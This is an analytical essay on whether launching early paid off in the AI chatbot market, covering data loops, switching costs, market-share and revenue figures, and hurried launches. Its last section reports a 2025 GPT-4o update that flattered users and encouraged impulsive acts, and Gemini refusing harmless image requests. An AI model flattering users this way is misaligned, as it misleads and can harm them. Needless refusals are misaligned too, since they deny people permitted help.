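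Search engines are the usual example of a product that improves with use. When someone clicks on the third result and doesn't come back, the search engine gets a simple, useful signal. A conversation with a chatbot is harder to learn from, because a user may thank it for a wrong answer or leave after a correct one. Asoni and colleagues think this makes it difficult to build a system that improves itself as efficiently as search does. They add that training new models on text written by older ones can make errors worse.

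The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright studied such loops before ChatGPT existed. Their *Is knowledge power?* gives seven reasons why a lead in customer data may not last, and most of them apply to chatbots.

- **Other improvements may matter more.** People buy a television for its picture, however well it recommends programmes. A chatbot may likewise gain more from a larger model than from more feedback.
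- **The benefit may level off.** A smart thermostat learns its owner's habits quickly, and then more data adds little. The set of written answers with which OpenAI began turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT was small enough that a rival could pay people to write as many.
- **Data can go out of date.** Feedback on a model's mistakes loses its value when the next model no longer makes them.
- **A newcomer may learn faster.** A firm with a better algorithm has more to gain from each new customer, so it can afford to offer a better price.
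- **Rivals can copy what they see.** Anyone with an account can study how a chatbot writes, what it refuses and how it presents an answer.
- **Rivals may find other data.** Spam filter companies can buy suitable data cheaply, which is one reason why there are dozens of them.
- **What a product learns from one user may not help the others.** A thermostat that knows when one family goes to bed is no better for the family next door.

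People disagree about how much of an advantage early users' data provides. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, an economics research organisation, has warned that data feedback loops could help tip the market for AI models towards one or a few companies. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2025) argues that data markets are thriving, so new developers can get the data they need. That argument is mainly about training text, so it doesn't settle whether records of millions of real conversations are equally easy to replace.

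Hagiu and Wright also wrote that a large amount of usage does matter when a product has to handle rare situations, or "edge cases," very reliably. A self-driving car that copes with 99% of situations is not good enough, and getting to 99.99% takes far more driving than getting to 90%. A few odd failures are tolerable in a chatbot that suggests films, but not in one that gives medical advice or spends a user's money. Bing's outbursts were a kind of edge case too.

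Existing data may also be the wrong kind. Hagiu and Wright quote the founder of x.ai (not Elon Musk's xAI), a start-up whose software arranged meetings by email. He said in 2015 that Google, despite its enormous store of emails and calendars, had no data for this task because nobody had yet recorded people negotiating with a machine. By the same reasoning, OpenAI got a new kind of data when it opened ChatGPT to the public, a few months before other companies began collecting similar data.

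A company benefits from the data feedback loop when it has many users and can learn from them. An early release can bring those users, but a company that releases later to a much larger audience could quickly gather as many conversations. The case for haste is strongest when each extra user keeps adding useful data for years and rivals cannot get that data elsewhere. There is little evidence that chatbots meet both conditions.

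### Memory and the cost of switching

Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, separates "across-user" learning, in which one customer's data improve the product for everyone, from "within-user" learning, in which they improve it only for that customer. A chatbot that remembers someone's job, family, writing style and current projects is an example of within-user learning.

This creates a switching cost. A person who moves to a rival has to explain everything again, and the new chatbot will be worse for a while even if its model is better. But Hagiu and Wright note that within-user learning gives a firm no advantage in winning new customers, because the firm knows nothing about them yet. Kantrowitz reports that most devices in Apptopia's data for early 2026 showed no chatbot use, so most potential customers faced no switching cost.

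Memory is the clearest source of advantage from an early start, because each month of use adds to what the user would lose by leaving. But this advantage begins only once the product has memory. ChatGPT carried nothing over between conversations when it launched, so its first users built up little that would have kept them from leaving. A company could have released a chatbot with memory a year later and given up very little of this advantage.

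How long a chatbot's memory holds customers also depends on whether they can take it with them. In January 2026 France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, opened an inquiry into chatbots, which led to its opinion on competition among AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026*. The Autorité said it was too early to predict how the sector would develop. It encouraged companies to let users take their data elsewhere (portability) and to make their products work with those of other companies (interoperability), and it asked for open standards.

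BTW Media, a trade publication that covered the opinion, suggested testing whether users can move their histories and project background to another chatbot without losing much. A file of old conversations isn't enough if the new chatbot can't use it. If moving remains difficult, BTW Media expects established companies to benefit long before a regulator could prove wrongdoing. If this data were easy to move, releasing early would bring less reward, and a company that had spent longer on safety could compete for customers who had already signed up elsewhere.

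Business customers face other switching costs. Lieberman lists the expense of adapting to a product, what staff have learned about using it, and the terms of the contract. Some of these costs are low for chatbots because people use them in ordinary language, so an employee who can write a good request for one can usually do so for another. Software built on a particular model is harder to move to a new one because its developers have to check that everything still works.

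### Using several chatbots at once

Customers can try a rival without switching. Regularly using several competing products is called multi-homing, and it makes an early lead less valuable because winning a customer first doesn't keep rivals out.

Kantrowitz reports Apptopia's finding that 20% of chatbot users were using at least two apps at the end of 2025, up from 5% at the end of 2023. Part of the increase may reflect wider choice, as some of the main rivals had no mobile app in 2023. The figure may also leave out people who use one chatbot on their phone and another in a browser or at work. Still, with four out of five users on a single app, the first chatbot most people try may well be the only one they use, which is a point in favour of releasing early.

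Organisations, by contrast, often use more than one model. Asoni and colleagues surveyed 323 people in May 2025, many of them senior managers. Of the 281 who answered a question about models, 80.4% said their organisation used products based on more than one model, and 38.4% said it used four or more. The share using more than one was above 90% in technology companies and about 69% in manufacturing. Asoni and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate hedge against dependence on one supplier.

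That survey has weaknesses. Only 0.5% of the people invited took part, and all were on the mailing list of a Harvard institute devoted to digital technology, so they were probably more interested in AI than most managers. Three of the paper's four authors work for a consultancy and had advised Microsoft on competition investigations into its partnership with OpenAI. The fourth later joined an advisory council at Anthropic. Microsoft and Anthropic would benefit if regulators thought the market was open. An organisation can also count as using four models when one department does most of its work with a single product and a few people experiment with the rest.

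Even so, the bias would have to be very large for the true share to be a small minority when the estimate is 80%. A company that sells AI to businesses should expect its customers to try competing models, and an early release gives it little protection from a rival with a better one. A company that offers a free app to the public has more reason to hurry, though its customers may be worth less.

### Brand and distribution

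A well-known name can protect a pioneer even without technical lock-in. Golder and Tellis describe the theory that people who find the first product works will prefer it to later ones, because they can't be sure the others will work as well. The pioneer can also become the standard by which people judge the rest of the market. Many people came to know chatbots through ChatGPT, so OpenAI may have gained in both ways. In Asoni and colleagues' survey, more than half of the organisations that used only one AI system had chosen ChatGPT, although that group had only about 55 members.

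The historical evidence is less favorable to early brands. Golder and Tellis quote magazine articles from the 1960s that praised Howard Johnson's, a pioneer of restaurant franchising, as the strongest company in its business. Most people today would guess that the pioneer was McDonald's. People remember the company that became large, and they often assume it was first.

An early release can also harm a brand. A company makes only one first impression, and part of Google's was an advertisement with a mistake in it. The brand advantage goes to the first product that works well enough for people to like it and tell others, so a company that releases something worse in order to be first may get attention without that advantage.

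Companies that were large before the AI race began have an advantage in distribution. Google can offer its chatbot to people who already use its search engine and Android phones, and Microsoft can add one to Windows and Office. Lieberman counts such assets among the main reasons established firms can let others go first. According to Kantrowitz, monthly visits to Google's Gemini rose from 268 million to 2 billion in the year to January 2026, while ChatGPT stayed well ahead, rising from 3.8 billion to 5.7 billion. These figures don't show how much of Gemini's growth came from distribution rather than a better model.

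A company that owns a popular search engine or phone system has reason to take its time, because its audience will still be there in six months. A start-up could conclude that it needs to hurry, so that its product becomes a habit before a larger company puts a similar one in front of everyone. Distribution does not guarantee success, though. Bing had not gained much of the search market even though Microsoft controlled the software on most personal computers.

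### Money, chips and better models

A successful launch can help a company raise money, and AI companies need a lot of it because a chatbot uses computing power for every answer, while an ordinary website costs almost nothing extra for each new visitor. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports an estimate by the consultancy EY that an AI agent carrying out a complex task cost $1.20 on average in 2026, compared with 4 cents for a single reply in 2023. A company that attracts millions of free users by launching first also has to start paying for their answers earlier.

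But investors don't insist on an early release. Asoni and colleagues note that by the spring of 2025, start-ups founded by the former OpenAI executives Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever were reportedly raising money at valuations in the tens of billions of dollars. Neither had released a product. Investors were paying for the founders' reputations and for the chance of a better model later. Those reputations came partly from OpenAI's success with the public, so ChatGPT's early release probably helped the founders raise money to compete with OpenAI.

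Money also buys scarce assets, such as chips and experienced staff, and a company can secure these through a partnership before it has any customers. A developer that gets computing power at cost from a cloud provider can get more of it than one that raises the same amount and pays market prices. Lieberman doubted that taking scarce resources first gives firms a large advantage in most markets. AI may be an exception while chips are short, since a rival can't simply buy more. Even then, the advantage goes to the company that signed the contract early, whether or not its product was already public.

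A company can also use its current model to help build the next one, by having it write code, run experiments or produce training data. If each model speeds up work on its successor, a small technical lead could grow. This is perhaps the most serious argument that being ahead in AI is different from being ahead in other industries. But it has little bearing on when to release a model, because a company can use its model internally before the public can. OpenAI's staff, for example, could work with GPT-4 during the seven months between the end of its training and its release.

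Keeping a strong model private may even protect such a lead better. A public release brings revenue that can pay for the next model, but it also shows competitors what is possible and how much catching up is worth. Google, for example, declared its "code red" only after ChatGPT had shown how many people wanted a chatbot.

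## Did the companies that moved first keep their lead?

Four years after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI still has the most widely used chatbot, but its lead has shrunk. Google, which hesitated in 2022, is second. Microsoft's own chatbot attracts few visitors, although the company has gained a great deal from its ties to OpenAI. Anthropic opened its chatbot, Claude, to the public in July 2023, months after the other three, and by autumn 2026 the company was earning more than OpenAI.

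### OpenAI has more users and a smaller share

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November 2023 that 100 million people used ChatGPT every week. In September 2026 the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026*, a monthly report by the marketing agency Momentic. OpenAI had missed an internal target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI misses revenue targets as Anthropic and Google close in*.

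OpenAI counts its own users, and it counts someone who asks one question in a week the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day. Most outside estimates come from Similarweb, an analytics firm that works out website visits from a panel of internet users and data that some sites share. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's market share falls to 68 percent as Gemini closes in* reported that, by Similarweb's figures, ChatGPT's share of visits to chatbot websites had fallen from 87.2% to 68% in the year to 25 December 2025. Momentic's figures, which use Similarweb's data on the seven largest chatbots, run to October 2026.

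| Chatbot | Launch | February 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | November 2022 | 76.5% | 73.1% | 54.7% | 56.6% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | February 2023, as Bing's chat feature | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini (Google) | March 2023, as Bard | 5.6% | 14.0% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | July 2023 | 1.4% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 11.7% |

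Much of ChatGPT's drop between the end of 2024 and February 2025 was due to DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that suddenly became popular and took 12.1% of visits in February. DeepSeek's share had fallen to about 4% by October.

A company's share of visits falls whenever total visits grow faster than its own. ChatGPT's monthly visits rose by half in the year to January 2026, as Kantrowitz reported, but Gemini's rose by 647% from a much smaller base. ChatGPT added more monthly visits, about 1.9 billion to Gemini's 1.7 billion, but if these were the only two chatbots, its share would have fallen from 93% to 74%.

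The fall since then is worse for OpenAI. ChatGPT had 6.17 billion visits in October 2025 and 6.05 billion a year later, a drop of 2%. Over the same period, total visits to all seven chatbots rose by 27%, from 8.43 billion to 10.68 billion, so visits to ChatGPT's six rivals roughly doubled.

Many of the people behind that growth were new to chatbots. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses Similarweb's data to estimate the share of people in 37 countries who visited the websites of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini each month. The average rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. Visitors aged 35 and over made up 48% of the total in February 2026, up from 38% two years before. Being first in 2022 gave OpenAI less of an advantage with people who tried their first chatbot in 2026, though some of the new visits to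 rivals must also have come from ChatGPT's own users.

Website visits miss much of the use of AI models. Similarweb counted 493 million visitors to ChatGPT's website in September 2026, well under half of the 1.2 billion people who OpenAI says use it every week. If both figures are roughly right, most of ChatGPT's users reach it through an app. That would explain how ChatGPT grew from fewer than one billion weekly users to 1.2 billion in nine months while its web traffic barely changed. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*, the web figures also exclude API use and coding tools, which bring in much of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue.

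But ChatGPT has lost share among app users too. Kantrowitz also reported Apptopia's estimate that ChatGPT's share of daily chatbot app users in the United States fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later. Gemini's share rose from 14.7% to 25.1%, and the share of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, rose from 1.6% to 15.2%. Apptopia put the market's growth that year at 152%. If that figure refers to the same daily users, the number using ChatGPT rose by about 65% even though its share fell.

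### Google's late gains and OpenAI's "code red"

Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024. At the end of that year, 21 months after Bard opened, the chatbot had only 5.4% of visits. Its share reached 18.2% in December 2025 and peaked at 28.6% in June 2026. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) calculates that ChatGPT lost about 23 percentage points of share between June 2025 and May 2026, with most going to Gemini and about seven to Claude.

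Google's own count also rose steeply. In February 2026 Pichai announced that the Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users, up from 650 million a quarter earlier. The count was 950 million in July and passed one billion in October. Google counts monthly users and OpenAI counts weekly users, so ChatGPT's lead is larger than it looks. OpenAI's weekly total misses most people who open ChatGPT only once a month.

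Pichai credited some of the growth to Gemini 3, which Google released in late 2025, and The Decoder thought the image generator Nano Banana Pro had also helped. Google's search engine and Android phones also brought people to Gemini, but Google already had both in 2023 and 2024, when few people used its chatbot. Distribution alone doesn't explain why the gains came when they did, unless Google also began to push the chatbot much harder in 2025. More likely, Google first needed a product that people wanted to go back to, and its enormous audience then made that product grow quickly.

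ChatGPT's traffic fell in November and December 2025, just as Gemini's was taking off. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in December Altman declared an eight-week "code red" and urged employees to refocus on OpenAI's core products. Google's managers had used the same phrase about ChatGPT three years earlier.

It is hard to tell how much the code red achieved. ChatGPT's traffic recovered in January 2026, but its share of visits kept falling until May, when it reached 53.7%. It then rose for four months, to 57.4% in September. Momentic attributes that rise mainly to rivals losing visits over the summer, as Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Copilot and the search chatbot Perplexity all did.

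Google's position has weakened as well. In October 2026 Gemini's website had 9% fewer visits than at its peak in May. ChatGPT had 8.1 times as many visits as Gemini in August 2025, 1.9 times as many in May 2026, and 2.3 times as many in October. Google started late and closed most of the gap, but by October it had not overtaken OpenAI.

### Microsoft did better as an investor than as a competitor

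In February 2023, Microsoft added the first large search chatbot to Bing to take users from Google's search engine. Despite heavy publicity, Bing's share of searches worldwide hardly changed. StatCounter, a firm that tracks web traffic, put it at about 3% in January 2023 and still below 4% at the end of that year.

Microsoft renamed the chatbot Copilot later in 2023. Its website had 80.1 million visits in October 2026, about one for every 75 visits to ChatGPT's. These figures understate Copilot's use because most people reach it inside Windows, the Edge browser or Microsoft 365, the company's office software.

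Even Copilot's web traffic may owe a lot to Microsoft's other products. The OECD team found that the sites most closely linked to Copilot's audience were Bing, a Microsoft login page and Microsoft's news site, MSN. In the spring of 2026, Copilot's visits in the United States roughly doubled, but about two thirds of them ended after a single page. Momentic interprets this to mean that Microsoft was sending people there from another of its products, and that they had not chosen to visit.

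Microsoft's accounts give some support to Nadella's argument that any user Bing won would add to the company's profit. Its revenue from search and advertising, after payments to the partners who send it traffic, was 12% higher in the quarter that ended in September 2026 than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). How much of the increase came from AI is unclear.

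Microsoft's ties to OpenAI have been worth far more. By late 2025 it had backed OpenAI with $13.75 billion and held a 27% stake, according to NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*. A year later OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. A 27% stake would be worth almost $340 billion at that price, but new investors will have reduced Microsoft's share, and it might get much less if it tried to sell.

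Because of its stake in OpenAI, Microsoft has to include part of OpenAI's results in its own. This cost it $3.09 billion in the quarter to September 2025, but brought a net gain of $207 million in the same quarter of 2026.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing business, had revenue of $33.17 billion in that quarter, up 48% from a year earlier and about three times Bing's annual revenue when the new version launched. Only part of Azure's growth comes from AI, because it also hosts a great deal of ordinary business software. But OpenAI is one of Azure's largest customers, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* reported that Microsoft also receives 20% of OpenAI's revenue.

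These gains have little to do with how early Microsoft released its own chatbot. The company first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and would have held the same stake had it released Bing's chat feature six months later, without the outbursts. ChatGPT's early release, which was OpenAI's decision, helped Microsoft much more than Bing's did. At most, the Bing launch may have persuaded some businesses that Azure was the place to buy AI.

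Google has hedged in a similar way. It has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and holds an economic stake of at least 6.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $114.5 billion on Google's computing services by 2033, and $44.9 billion on Microsoft's. Both companies will earn money from the AI market even if people prefer another company's chatbot.

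### Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, an account of the document the company published before selling shares to the public. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was still nearly three times Anthropic's.

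In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Both companies' revenue grew by almost half from the previous quarter, which was a slowdown for Anthropic, whose revenue had more than doubled the quarter before.

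OpenAI's revenue growth then stalled. At the end of November its annualised revenue, or what it would earn in a year at its current pace, was about $50 billion. This was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook, according to a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. People familiar with the matter blamed a poor reception for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. Sales had surged in September after the company released GPT-6, which users liked. Launching first did little to protect OpenAI's revenue when its newest model disappointed customers.

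A large consumer audience has also brought in less revenue per person than a smaller number of business customers. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in November that consumers and businesses each supplied half of the company's revenue and that ChatGPT had more than 100 million subscribers. About one in twelve of its 1.2 billion weekly users would therefore be paying. The consumer half of the quarter's $10 billion in revenue comes to about $4 per weekly user. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year.

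Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is reliably profitable. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. OpenAI loses far more money, according to the Journal.

### How the two companies count revenue

Accounting explains part of the gap between $17 billion and $10 billion. Both companies sell some of their AI through cloud providers such as Amazon, which bill the customer and keep part of the payment. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud provider $100. Anthropic records the whole $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. For some of these sales, OpenAI records only the part it keeps. That part is 20% for sales through Microsoft's cloud, so OpenAI would record $20.

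Accountants call Anthropic's method gross and OpenAI's net. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that the choice depends largely on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, so neither method is necessarily wrong.

A fair comparison has to count both companies' revenue the same way. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that net counting would reduce its revenue by 6% to 10%. Anthropic's disclosures imply a larger reduction. In the first half of 2026, the fees it paid to cloud providers and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from almost nothing a year before. That increase was about 17% of its revenue for the period, although some of the fees may have been for other services. Taking 17% off the third-quarter figure leaves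 about $14 billion, still well above OpenAI's $10 billion.

The other method is to count OpenAI's sales gross. In April 2026, Semafor reported an estimate that this would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's annualised revenue, or $2 billion a quarter. OpenAI has grown a great deal since then, but even if the adjustment had doubled by the autumn, its third-quarter revenue would have been about $14 billion, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion. Anthropic's revenue was between a fifth and a half higher than OpenAI's, depending on the method.

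Annualised figures are less reliable than quarterly ones. In the autumn of 2026 many investors believed that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. According to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*, they had started with an estimate of $40 billion for August, calculated with Anthropic's methods, and added the 70% growth that OpenAI had told them about. OpenAI's own figure for September was $50 billion.

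### Was Anthropic late or early?

Anthropic had a chatbot in 2022 and held it back, and four years later it earns more than the company that went first. That could be an argument for patience, but Claude did not do well with the general public as a late entrant. In January 2026, two and a half years after its public release, it had 2.3% of visits to chatbot websites. Its share began to grow quickly only that spring, when Anthropic was already earning billions of dollars from businesses.

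Most explanations of Anthropic's revenue start with programming. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits the company's early focus on training models to write code, which attracted a steady stream of business customers. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code, a coding agent released in 2025, the biggest catalyst of the company's growth. By February 2026 Anthropic had about a third of the business market for AI models, against 25% for OpenAI, according to survey data from the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Nolan cited. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in reporting a high share.

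Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the analyst. That was about an eighth of Anthropic's total, which The Decoder put at about $19 billion at roughly the same time. Claude Code's importance to Anthropic is probably greater than its share of revenue, because other companies pay to use Claude in their own coding tools and programmers who like Claude Code may recommend it to their employers.

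Anthropic wasn't the first to sell a coding tool either. Microsoft's GitHub put GitHub Copilot on general sale in June 2022. It originally ran on an OpenAI model and mostly suggested the next few lines while a programmer typed. Claude Code can carry out a whole task, such as finding a fault, changing several files and running the tests. Anthropic was early with this newer kind of tool but late to the broader market, much like the "early leaders" in Golder and Tellis's history of consumer brands, which entered after the pioneer and invested heavily in a product that others had shown to be valuable.

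Sales channels helped too. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft can all buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts, and these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft limited what it could sell through other clouds. Friar said in November that the contract had restricted the company and that Anthropic had shown her how powerful selling through cloud providers was (杨, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*, DoNews). OpenAI accepted those terms in return for the money and computing power that made its early start possible, while a company that entered later could choose its partners more freely.

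The case for entering coding early is stronger than the case for entering chatbots late, but good models and wide distribution explain companies' success at least as much as timing does. Anthropic's lead may not last. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It warned investors that large customers could cut their spending and that the cloud companies selling Claude could favour their own models.

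### What the record can show

Four companies are too few to support a general rule, and all four are well-funded survivors. When others are included, both early and late entrants have succeeded and failed. Perplexity launched its search chatbot in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT, and by October 2026 its web traffic had fallen 60% in a year. DeepSeek and Grok entered late and each had a burst of growth, but DeepSeek then settled at about 3.5% of visits, and Grok lost more than a quarter of its web traffic in six months.

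The best evidence that going first helped OpenAI is from the end of 2024. Several rivals had matched GPT-4 by then, and Google and Microsoft had been offering free chatbots for well over a year, yet ChatGPT still had 87% of visits. OpenAI had newer models than GPT-4, so quality explains some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Habit and a famous name probably kept many people from trying anything else, at least until Google's products improved enough to attract attention.

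A rough comparison between countries shows no sign that a longer period without Google's chatbot gave ChatGPT a lasting advantage. Google opened Bard in the United Kingdom in March 2023, in the European Union that July and in Canada only in early 2024. According to Momentic's data for September 2026, ChatGPT's share of visits was highest in the United Kingdom, where Bard opened first, at 68.2%. It was 64.3% in Canada and just under 63% in both France and Germany. These countries differ in many other ways, and a few months may be too short to have a visible effect three years later.

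Italy is the only one of the 18 countries in Momentic's comparison where Gemini has more visits than ChatGPT, by 44.8% to 43.5%. Italy banned ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, but the ban is probably not the reason. Gemini is close behind ChatGPT in Vietnam and Turkey, which had no such ban, and Bard had not yet opened in Italy when the ban was in force.

The companies also changed several things at once. In 2025 Google improved its models, added a popular image generator and could send people to Gemini from its other products. Anthropic released better models while selling through more cloud providers. Public data are not enough to separate the effects of these changes from one another, or from the effect of having started early or late.

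A strict test of first-mover advantage would also require knowing what Google would have done in 2023 without ChatGPT. It might have kept its chatbot internal for another year, in which case OpenAI could have tested for several more months and lost little. Or it might have released a more careful version to an audience that had never heard of OpenAI, and by delaying, OpenAI could have missed out on most of its 1.2 billion users.

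## What have hurried releases cost users and companies?

Haste is to blame for a failed launch only if more testing would probably have prevented the failure. A company can test a product for a year and still miss a fault, or it can find the fault and release the product anyway. Whether more testing would have helped is clearer for some of the best-known failures since 2022 than for others.

### Galactica lasted three days

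Meta released a language model called Galactica on 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT came out. Meta had trained the model on scientific papers, textbooks and encyclopedias, and opened a website where anyone could ask it for a summary of research or a draft article.

Scientists soon found that Galactica could write nonsense in the style of a journal. It produced an article about the history of bears in space and credited made-up papers to real researchers. Its filter also rejected requests about some legitimate subjects, such as queer theory. Meta closed the website after three days.

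Meta would have learned little from testing Galactica longer, because the company already knew the main fault and warned visitors that the model could make things up. Meta's mistake was to offer it as a scientific tool. ChatGPT also invented facts, but OpenAI presented it as a research preview, and people forgave its errors far more readily.

Meta closed the Galactica website after three days. Few people can have relied on the model in that time, so the release mainly hurt Meta, which faced some ridicule and lost its two-week lead over OpenAI. Researchers could still download the model's weights after the website closed.

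### Google's pictures and search answers

On 1 February 2024 Google added an image generator to Bard, which it renamed Gemini a week later. Users who asked for pictures of German soldiers from 1943 received images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-style uniforms, and Gemini refused some requests for pictures of white people. Three weeks after the launch, Google stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people.

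Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained the next day that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people. This was a reasonable aim, because image generators tend to repeat biases in their training data, for example by drawing every doctor as a man. But Google had not allowed for requests where showing a range of people would be plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

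A tester with a list of historical subjects could have found the first problem in an afternoon. Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in March that the company had "definitely messed up," mostly because it hadn't tested thoroughly. Of these failures, this is the one that extra testing would most clearly have prevented.

Alphabet's shares fell more than 4% on the Monday after the pause, cutting about $90 billion from the company's value, but recovered within about a month. Google had hoped to restore the feature in a few weeks but took six months, so users went without it for far longer than a careful launch would have delayed it.

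Google's next public failure followed a much longer trial. In May 2024 the company began showing AI Overviews, short answers written by a language model, above ordinary search results for everyone in the United States. Within days, people were sharing an answer that recommended adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an old Reddit joke. Another answer, based on an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion, advised eating at least one small rock a day.

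Google had tested an earlier version with volunteers for a year, so it is hard to blame the fault on a shortage of time. Liz Reid, the head of Google's search business, pointed out that before Google's answer became famous, hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat. Volunteers mostly ask what they want to know, so finding this fault would have taken testers who deliberately asked silly questions or checked whether the system could recognise a joke.

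Reid announced more than a dozen changes at the end of May, including limits on the use of satire and forum posts. She also said content breaking Google's policies had appeared for fewer than one in seven million distinct searches that produced an overview. That figure excludes false answers that broke no policy, which were the ones people were laughing at.

Google kept AI Overviews after it produced advice to eat rocks, and by July 2025 the feature had two billion monthly users. The embarrassment did the company almost no lasting harm. Most readers could tell that the advice was wrong, but a wrong answer about a medicine is harder to recognise, and anyone who follows it bears all of the harm.

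### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. The new version was more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's first statement on the fault, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

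OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor sycophancy because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

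OpenAI then put the update through its usual checks.

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Safety tests that can stop a launch | Mostly covered help for malicious users, with some high-stakes topics such as suicide and health |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |
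| Conversations with experienced staff | Some testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |

The only warning was in the last row. The testers did not mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few testers' impressions. It launched the update and said a week later that this had been the wrong decision.

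OpenAI's staff monitored use of the new version over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when they are hard to measure and users like the model. It also planned an extra trial phase with volunteers in some cases and promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

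A longer trial of the same kind would probably have missed the problem too, since users enjoyed the flattery. OpenAI needed a different test, or more respect for its testers' judgement. OpenAI mentioned no rival or deadline in its account, so the episode is better evidence that it trusted its metrics too much than that it was racing competitors. Still, a few more days would have given someone time to find out why the model felt wrong to testers.

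Nobody can say how much harm the update did in four or five days.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

OpenAI's admission concerned the flattering update of April 2025, but most of the lawsuits about GPT-4o concern its original release on 13 May 2024. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents brought the best-known case, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update.

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI hurried the original release of GPT-4o to beat Google. They claim that Sam Altman learned Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May 2024 and ordered GPT-4o released a day earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. One plaintiff's complaint, Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team and compressed months of safety testing into a single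 week. Altman is a defendant in many of these cases.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's conference. Some evidence for the short testing period comes from outside the lawsuits. In July 2024, employees told The Washington Post anonymously that the team checking the model for catastrophic risks had about a week to do its tests. One of them said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and the complaints now quote that remark. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

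Other testing of GPT-4o took longer. miclchen's collection of published testing periods, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes OpenAI's statement that outside experts had access to versions of the model starting in early March 2024, about ten weeks before the launch. Both accounts can be true, because the outside experts worked with early versions and the one-week check came at the end.

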